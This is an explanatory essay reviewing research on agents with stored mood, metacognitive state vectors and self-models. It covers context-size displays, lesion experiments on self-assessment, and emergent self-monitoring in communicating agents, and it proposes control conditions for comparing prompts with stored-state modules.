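In *Feeling First, Speaking Second*, Buscaroli and Tamburini (2026) built an agent that stores its mood as a sentence, which the model rewrites after each message, for example from "anxious" to "terrified". The model then makes a plan, writes a private emotional reaction, and combines the two in a reply. They tested it with Qwen3 4B playing a cynical intellectual in therapy and a frightened worker under police interrogation. A judge model rated the inner monologues as coherent and believable, but under high pressure the plan could override the emotion, so storing a mood doesn't ensure that it affects what the agent does. The design also doesn't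 limit how far the mood can change in one turn, so how steady it stays depends on the model's own judgement about the text.

The categories in a written state may matter more than its format. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes a model separate facts, rules of thumb and emotions before it decides. With this method, repeated decisions became more consistent in most of the tested models, but structured forms without these categories had a different effect. Consistency here means that a model gives the same answer when asked again, so the result doesn't show that a state lasts over a conversation.

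### Feeding back a true reading

A valence of −0.4 doesn't have to correspond to anything inside Qwen, so the stored mood can't be inaccurate. Other modules feed back a quantity that the software can measure exactly. Xu, Li and Zhang did this for working memory, the text in an agent's prompt, in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026).

An agent that works for hours collects more text than its prompt can hold, and has to decide what to keep. Xu and colleagues found that models are bad at judging how much text they have collected. When asked for the total size of their transcript, four models were typically off by 43% to 84%. Their estimates for single blocks of text, such as one search result, were off by 24% to 37%.

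The VISTA system divides the prompt into labelled blocks and adds a display of each block's size, age and status, along with the space left. The agent can archive blocks and read them back word for word. With the display, the error for total size dropped to zero in all four models.

Xu and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 3 Flash on 75 long office tasks, removing one component at a time.

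| Version | Tasks solved | Blocks archived | Times the agent read from the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38 of 75 | 69 | 105 |
| Without the display | 28 of 75 | 255 | 57 |

Without the display, the agent still had the archive, but it stored nearly four times as much there and looked at it about half as often. Rewording the instructions or changing the display's layout altered the score by only a point or two. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on the information in the display and hardly at all on the prompt's wording.

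If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap of ten tasks about one time in ten, so the scores alone are not decisive. But the display also raised scores on a research benchmark (from 50.0% to 58.0%) and on a set of general assistant tasks (from 68.5% to 73.3%), and the change in archiving is hard to attribute to chance.

A theorem in the same paper explains why blind archiving is wasteful. Suppose a prompt contains n blocks and is too long by the length of one bulky block, which the agent will never need again. The other blocks are smaller by a factor of κ, and the agent will need all of them later. If it archives the bulky block first, it is done. Otherwise, it may have to put away up to κ useful blocks and fetch them again. Let I be the number of bits of information the agent has about which block is the bulky one. The expected number of useful blocks it puts away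 is then at least

κ × [1 − (I + 1) / log₂((n − κ) / κ)]

or zero if that expression is negative. With 100 blocks and κ = 4, the logarithm is about 4.6. An agent with no information must put away at least 3.1 useful blocks on average, and one that picks at random puts away 3.9. An agent that can see all the sizes puts away none.

The display makes the whole system, software and model together, better at monitoring itself. It doesn't make the model introspective, because the model reads the sizes from its prompt and would presumably accept false ones. Xu and colleagues didn't test false sizes. Such a test would show how far the agent relies on the display when it conflicts with the agent's own impression of the text.

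An equivalent display for frustration would need a measurement of it. Developers could fit a probe to the model's activations and write its output into the prompt, so that the number described an internal state. Aoki and colleagues gave models probe scores in this way but didn't tell them what the scores meant, because they wanted to test control. None of the studies described here fed a labelled probe reading back to an agent and measured whether it worked more consistently.

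### A vector for thinking about thinking

The most explicit proposal for a stored metacognitive state comes from Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?*. Their "metacognitive state vector" has five numbers from 0 to 100, each a weighted average of several scores:

- Emotional response combines the intensities of different emotions.
- Correctness evaluation combines logical consistency, factual accuracy and fit with the context.
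- Experiential matching measures how much an answer resembles stored knowledge and earlier answers.
- Conflicting information covers contradictions within an answer, between sources and over time.
- Problem importance combines consequences, urgency and scope.

The vector controls a group of language models. The models answer easy questions in parallel, and the software combines their answers. Signs of trouble, such as high conflict or low correctness, start a slower process in which models take roles such as expert, critic and evaluator and build on one another's answers. Sethi and colleagues compare the two modes to fast and slow thinking in people. They define uncertainty as 1 − correctness, with correctness rescaled from 0 to 1, and write that low uncertainty triggers the slower process, but they must mean high uncertainty.

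The vector also determines how strongly each model influences the others. The software divides a weighted sum of the five numbers by 10 and applies the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Sethi and colleagues give an example with three invented models and suggested weights. The first model, a critic, has a correctness score of 30 and a conflict score of 80. Its weighted sum is 54, so its influence is 0.9955. The second, an expert, has a correctness score of 90 and a conflict score of 20. Its weighted sum is 54.5, so its influence is 0.9957. With these settings, a doubtful model and a confident one have practically the same influence, so the vector would hardly affect this part of the system. Different weights or a rescaled sum could fix that, but the example shows that recording a state doesn't ensure that it has an effect.

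Sethi and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say they don't claim to have shown metacognition in the human sense. Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu (2026) describe the first working version, which uses Llama 3.2, in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*. They demonstrate it on three questions. The system answered "What is the capital of California?" in the fast mode and switched to the slow one for a question about a mathematical algorithm and one about whether people use only 10% of their brains. They report no benchmark results and no comparison with a system without the vector.

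In this version, the models report the five numbers themselves, and Courchaine and colleagues leave checking them to future work. The module therefore stores and passes on the same unverified self-reports that a simple prompt would produce. It may also amplify their errors. In the slow mode, the software gives more weight to models that report higher correctness, and it can stop the discussion early once reported confidence passes 85%. An overconfident model would therefore have more influence and receive less criticism. A useful first test would be whether models report higher correctness for right answers than for wrong ones, and whether using the vector to choose between the fast and slow modes works better than choosing at random.

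## What does removing a self-model component show?

Researchers can learn what a component does by removing it and seeing what the system can no longer do. Neurologists have long studied brain injuries this way, and neural network researchers have borrowed their word for the damage, "lesion". A lesion in a network can be far more precise than a brain injury, because researchers can set a single vector to zero, replace it with noise or delete one line of a prompt. They can then run the same network with and without the change.

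### Two abilities that come apart

If an agent without its self-model can neither do its task nor judge its own answers, the lesion may have damaged the agent as a whole. A dissociation, in which self-assessment collapses while task performance holds, is more informative. But self-assessment might be the more fragile ability, so that almost any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second lesion ruins task performance but spares self-assessment. An agent with that second lesion would give many wrong answers and correctly rate them as doubtful.

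Blindsight is a dissociation seen in some people with damage to the visual cortex. They can locate or tell apart objects better than chance while insisting that they see nothing and are only guessing.

Higher-order theories of consciousness, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped to develop, hold that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. This suggests a functional prediction that researchers can test without settling whether anything is conscious. If accurate self-assessment needs a part that re-represents the system's own states, then a system that loses this part should keep its skills but no longer be able to tell when they are working.

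### Setting a self-model to zero

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested this prediction on small agents in a grid world, which are not language models. The agent sees a noisy cue of one of two types and moves to one of two zones to indicate which type it was. On half the trials, it also reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Anything lower counts as declining to bet.

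The agent keeps information about the cue in a workspace of four memory slots. Its self-model is a separate vector, computed from 89 numbers that describe the workspace, the agent's recurrent memory, the scores of its possible actions and its uncertainty. Phua trained the agent to imitate a program that plays perfectly, and trained its confidence output to predict whether the agent's choice would be correct.

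Psychologists call performance on a task type 1 and the ability to judge one's own answers type 2. The type-2 AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose an agent gave its three correct answers confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Ties count as half, so an agent that always gives the same confidence scores 0.5.

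Phua ran each of 20 trained agents twice, once intact and once with the self-model vector set to zero.

| | Intact | Self-model set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | higher for correct answers | almost constant, about 0.54 |

The agent's wiring made this result nearly inevitable, though it looks like artificial blindsight. The confidence output receives only the self-model vector, and in this experiment the part that chooses actions receives only the workspace. With the vector set to zero, the confidence output gets the same input on every trial and must produce almost the same number. The choice of actions is unaffected because it never depended on the vector. Replacing the vector with noise or shuffling it also lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, which confirms that the confidence depended on the vector's content.

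Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but it comes from one lesion and shows only half of the pattern. Phua also switched off the workspace while leaving the self-model in place, and this did not produce the other half. The AUROC fell to 0.49, which is not decisive alone, because an agent that can only guess cannot tell its right guesses from its wrong ones, even with a working monitor. But with a working monitor, the agent would have low confidence on every trial, and it declined to bet on only 13.6% of trials, up from 4.4%.

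The wiring did not guarantee some of the findings. The intact agents learned to judge their answers well, and their self-models compressed the 89 inputs to about two independent dimensions. The compressed vector predicted correctness better than a standard compression that keeps whatever varies most. So the self-model learned to select information relevant to its own errors.

### From one trained agent to every system

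Phua's lesion shows that these trained agents relied on their self-models for confidence. It doesn't show that accurate self-assessment always needs a part of this kind, which is the broader higher-order prediction. Similarly, if a mechanic cuts the wire to a car's fuel gauge, the car drives as well as before but the needle stops following the fuel level. The needle relied on the wire, but a driver without a gauge could still estimate the remaining fuel from the distance covered.

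Phua reports that agents without self-models scored about 0.5, but only the agents with self-models were trained to judge their own answers. Testing the broader claim would require giving the same training to an agent that has no self-model and whose confidence output reads the workspace directly. If that agent also reached 0.92, a separate component would be unnecessary. Among language models, Gemma 3 27B is a partial counterexample, since it reports a stored assessment of its answer without a component built for that purpose.

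Removing a self-model sometimes helps rule out an explanation. Phua added noise to the workspace of agents doing a memory task. Noise at 4% of the signal's size was enough to reduce accuracy to 75% in agents with a workspace but no self-model. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was half the size of the signal. They also stayed robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let them act directly on the workspace. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something else about their design or training, not from the self-model filtering out noise.

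### When the removed part contains the answer

With language agents, researchers can remove parts of the text instead of parts of the network. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models prompts with separate fields for reasons, memories, persistent states and constraints. The model had to choose from a short list of action codes, such as "option A", "veto" or "defer". In each case, one field determined the correct action. For example, a memory field might record which option the agent had committed to earlier.

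Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy in choosing the correct action was 0.998 with the decisive field and 0.037 without it. Picking at random from the list would have scored well above 0.037, so the model presumably fell back on a default action that was rarely correct. A milder lesion, which Jia ran on four models, lowered accuracy by only 0.041 on average. Jia attributes the difference to how completely each lesion removed the decisive information. A small drop after a lesion can therefore mean that the information was still available elsewhere in the prompt.

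Jia then supplied parts of the prompt on their own, using two other models.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only the decisive field | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only a general prior over actions | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Only the surface description | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| A decisive field from another case | 0.008 | 0.017 |

Jia's own audit found that, in all 240 prompts behind the second row, the field contained the code of the correct action. A typical field included the statement that the evidence "selects ACT_B", so the model only had to copy the code. The result therefore doesn't show that a single piece of state is enough to control the agent, and Jia states that the experiment was not a test of hidden reasoning. It used the same 20 families of tasks as the lesion on Qwen2.5 32B, so the field removed in that lesion probably contained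 the code as well.

The last row shows that, when given a field from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini chose that field's action 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max did so 53.3% of the time. An agent with a working model of its own commitments might have noticed that the field was not its own. In this experiment, a few lines of software instead checked whether the field belonged to the current case and deferred the action if it did not. This reduced the share of wrong fields that the system followed to 3.3% for both models.

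These experiments therefore show that an agent acts on the state it is given, and they would give the same result if the state described a stranger. A better test of a self-model would leave the action out of the field. The prompt might include the agent's error count, such as four errors in the last ten steps, and the agent would have to infer that it should slow down or ask for help.

Measuring how closely actions follow the supplied state is still useful in practice. Jia also asked six models which files a programmer would have to change to fix 300 real software problems. A score for how well a model's answers followed the relevant state improved predictions of whether it would name a correct file, raising the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.935.

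### A model of someone else's mind

A component with "self" in its name does not necessarily represent the system that contains it. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) describes a "mental world model" that reads a series of events and predicts what a particular person in them will think and do. Its Self Fix component represents that person's attachments to people, objects and their own position in relationships, while its Object Fix component represents the person's settled interpretations of events and rules.

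When Wang and Tong removed both components, the system's prediction accuracy fell from 95.0% to 62.0%, and the share of event sequences it predicted without error fell from 83.3% to 32.3%. The system models the mind of a character in the sequence, so this result concerns its understanding of other people. Developers could apply the same method to an assistant's own transcript, but the system would then infer the assistant's frustration from events, as any reader of the transcript would.

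The components also contribute less than the size of the drop suggests. Gemini-3.8-Flash, an ordinary language model without this architecture, scored 73.8% on the same test, which is better than the system with two parts missing. The full system scored 21 points higher than the ordinary model, but removing the two components lowered its score by 33. Later stages take input from Self Fix and Object Fix, so removing these components probably left those stages with incomplete input. The architecture alone may not explain even the 21-point gain, because the system prompts language models to carry out its many steps and so uses much more computation for each prediction.

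### Agents that have never read human text

When a language model describes monitoring itself, it may only be imitating human text. To rule this out, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small recurrent networks that started with no language. Each agent has a private state with three possible values, which it receives as input only at the first of ten steps. At every step, it has to act correctly on its own state and its partner's. It can also send one of six tokens or stay silent. The tokens start without meaning, and the pair has to develop meanings for them during training. Each token sent carries a small penalty, so an agent does better by staying silent once its partner has received its state.

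The environment also returns an echo of each agent's last message and sometimes replaces it with a random token. An agent that monitors its own output should notice the wrong token and speak again. The agents learned to do this, and on average were 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak after a corrupted echo than after a correct one, although the effect varied and two of the ten pairs barely responded.

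Wu and Xiao applied their lesion during training, which gave the agents a chance to find another solution. Phua's method lacks this advantage because it removes a part from a network that has already been trained. Agents that never had an echo communicated almost as well as the others, but they did not develop the response. By the last step, however, a probe of these agents' activations could detect with 96% accuracy whether their previous message had been corrupted. The agents had presumably inferred this from their partners' behaviour, a slower source of the information than the echo.

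Removing the echo takes away both the agent's information about itself and one varying input. Wu and Xiao separated these effects with a yoked control, in which each agent received a token it had sent at the same step of a different episode. This feedback had the same statistics as a real echo but no connection to the current message. In a fourth condition, each agent saw both agents' tokens in random order, with no label to show which was its own.

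The table shows how changing a token in the feedback affected the probability that the agent would speak at the next step. These effects are larger than the 11.8 points above because the researchers forced a mismatch and used a different measure.

| Feedback during training | Gain in accuracy from communication | Response to a change in own token | Response to a change in partner's token |
|---|---|---|---|
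| Echo | +54 points | +23.1 points | −0.1 |
| No echo | +52 points | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Yoked | +53 points | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both tokens, unlabelled | +52 points | +23.5 points | +7.0 |

The yoked agents learned to ignore the extra line, so an extra input alone was not enough to produce the response. The agents with unlabelled tokens had to learn which token was their own. They reacted much more strongly to changes in that token, although nobody had built this distinction between self and other into them.

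The agents must also have compared the echo with the token they had selected, rather than the token they had sent. When the researchers forced an agent to send a token it had not selected, and the echo correctly reported that token, the agent was as likely to speak again as when only the echo was wrong. If it had compared the echo with the token it sent, it would have found no mismatch when the token was forced. Claude appeared to consult its earlier state in a similar way when Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say a prefilled word.

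This is the best evidence among the four studies for a learned form of self-monitoring, and imitation of human self-description cannot explain it. But the self-monitoring is very limited, since the agents monitor one token at a time through a feedback channel that the researchers provided. Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious. No one has tested whether a language model would learn to use a similar channel for something like frustration.

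### Controls for comparing a prompt with a module

Suppose developers want to know whether the spreadsheet assistant behaves more consistently when it has a stored frustration score than when it is instructed to keep its own rating. They could run the same conversations with four versions of the assistant. Comparing it only with and without the module would be a poor test, because the module adds several things at once.

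| Version | What the software adds to the transcript |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The assistant's own rating from the previous turn |
| Module | A score that the software has stored and updated |
| Scrambled module | The stored score from the same turn of another conversation |
| Module with an irrelevant cue | The correct score and an unrelated number, such as how many files are open |

The prompt and the module need the same information. Jia acknowledges that one comparison favoured the structured agent by giving it more relevant facts. The working-memory display had the same advantage, because it gave agents sizes that the others had to estimate. Subaharan's conditions do not separate storing a mood from describing one in the prompt. If the software calculates the score from the user's messages, both versions have the same facts as long as those messages stay in the prompt. If the score comes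 from a probe, the module has information that the transcript lacks. The developers would then need a fifth version that displays the latest probe reading without storing or smoothing it. Any advantage the module had over that version would come from its memory, and the rest of its advantage over the prompt would come from the measurement.

The versions also need to use the same number of tokens and model calls, since longer text gives a model more computation. Jia did this in a small test with Qwen2.5 1.5B, padding the prompts to the same length and fixing every reply at 32 tokens. The model scored 0.900 with the decisive field and 0.325 with only a prior over actions. Since the lengths were equal and only one prompt contained the decisive field, the gap could be due to information but not to length. Jia's larger experiments did not match the versions as closely.

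The scrambled score serves the same purpose as Wu and Xiao's yoked feedback, although here the developers would introduce it after training. It keeps the format and typical values of the correct score but has no connection to the current conversation. If the assistant does equally well with it, the content of the score doesn't matter. However, a score from another conversation may rise and fall as smoothly as the correct one, and an assistant that follows it could sound steady while being irritable with a polite user. Raters should therefore judge both whether the assistant's tone suits the conversation and whether it stays the same from turn to turn.

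The irrelevant cue tests whether the assistant responds to the score or to any number in that part of the prompt. The assistant's replies should stay the same when the number of open files rises from two to eight. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max passed Jia's version of this test without error, but they were given a field that named the correct action. The test would be harder for an assistant that sees two bare numbers and has to know which one is about itself.
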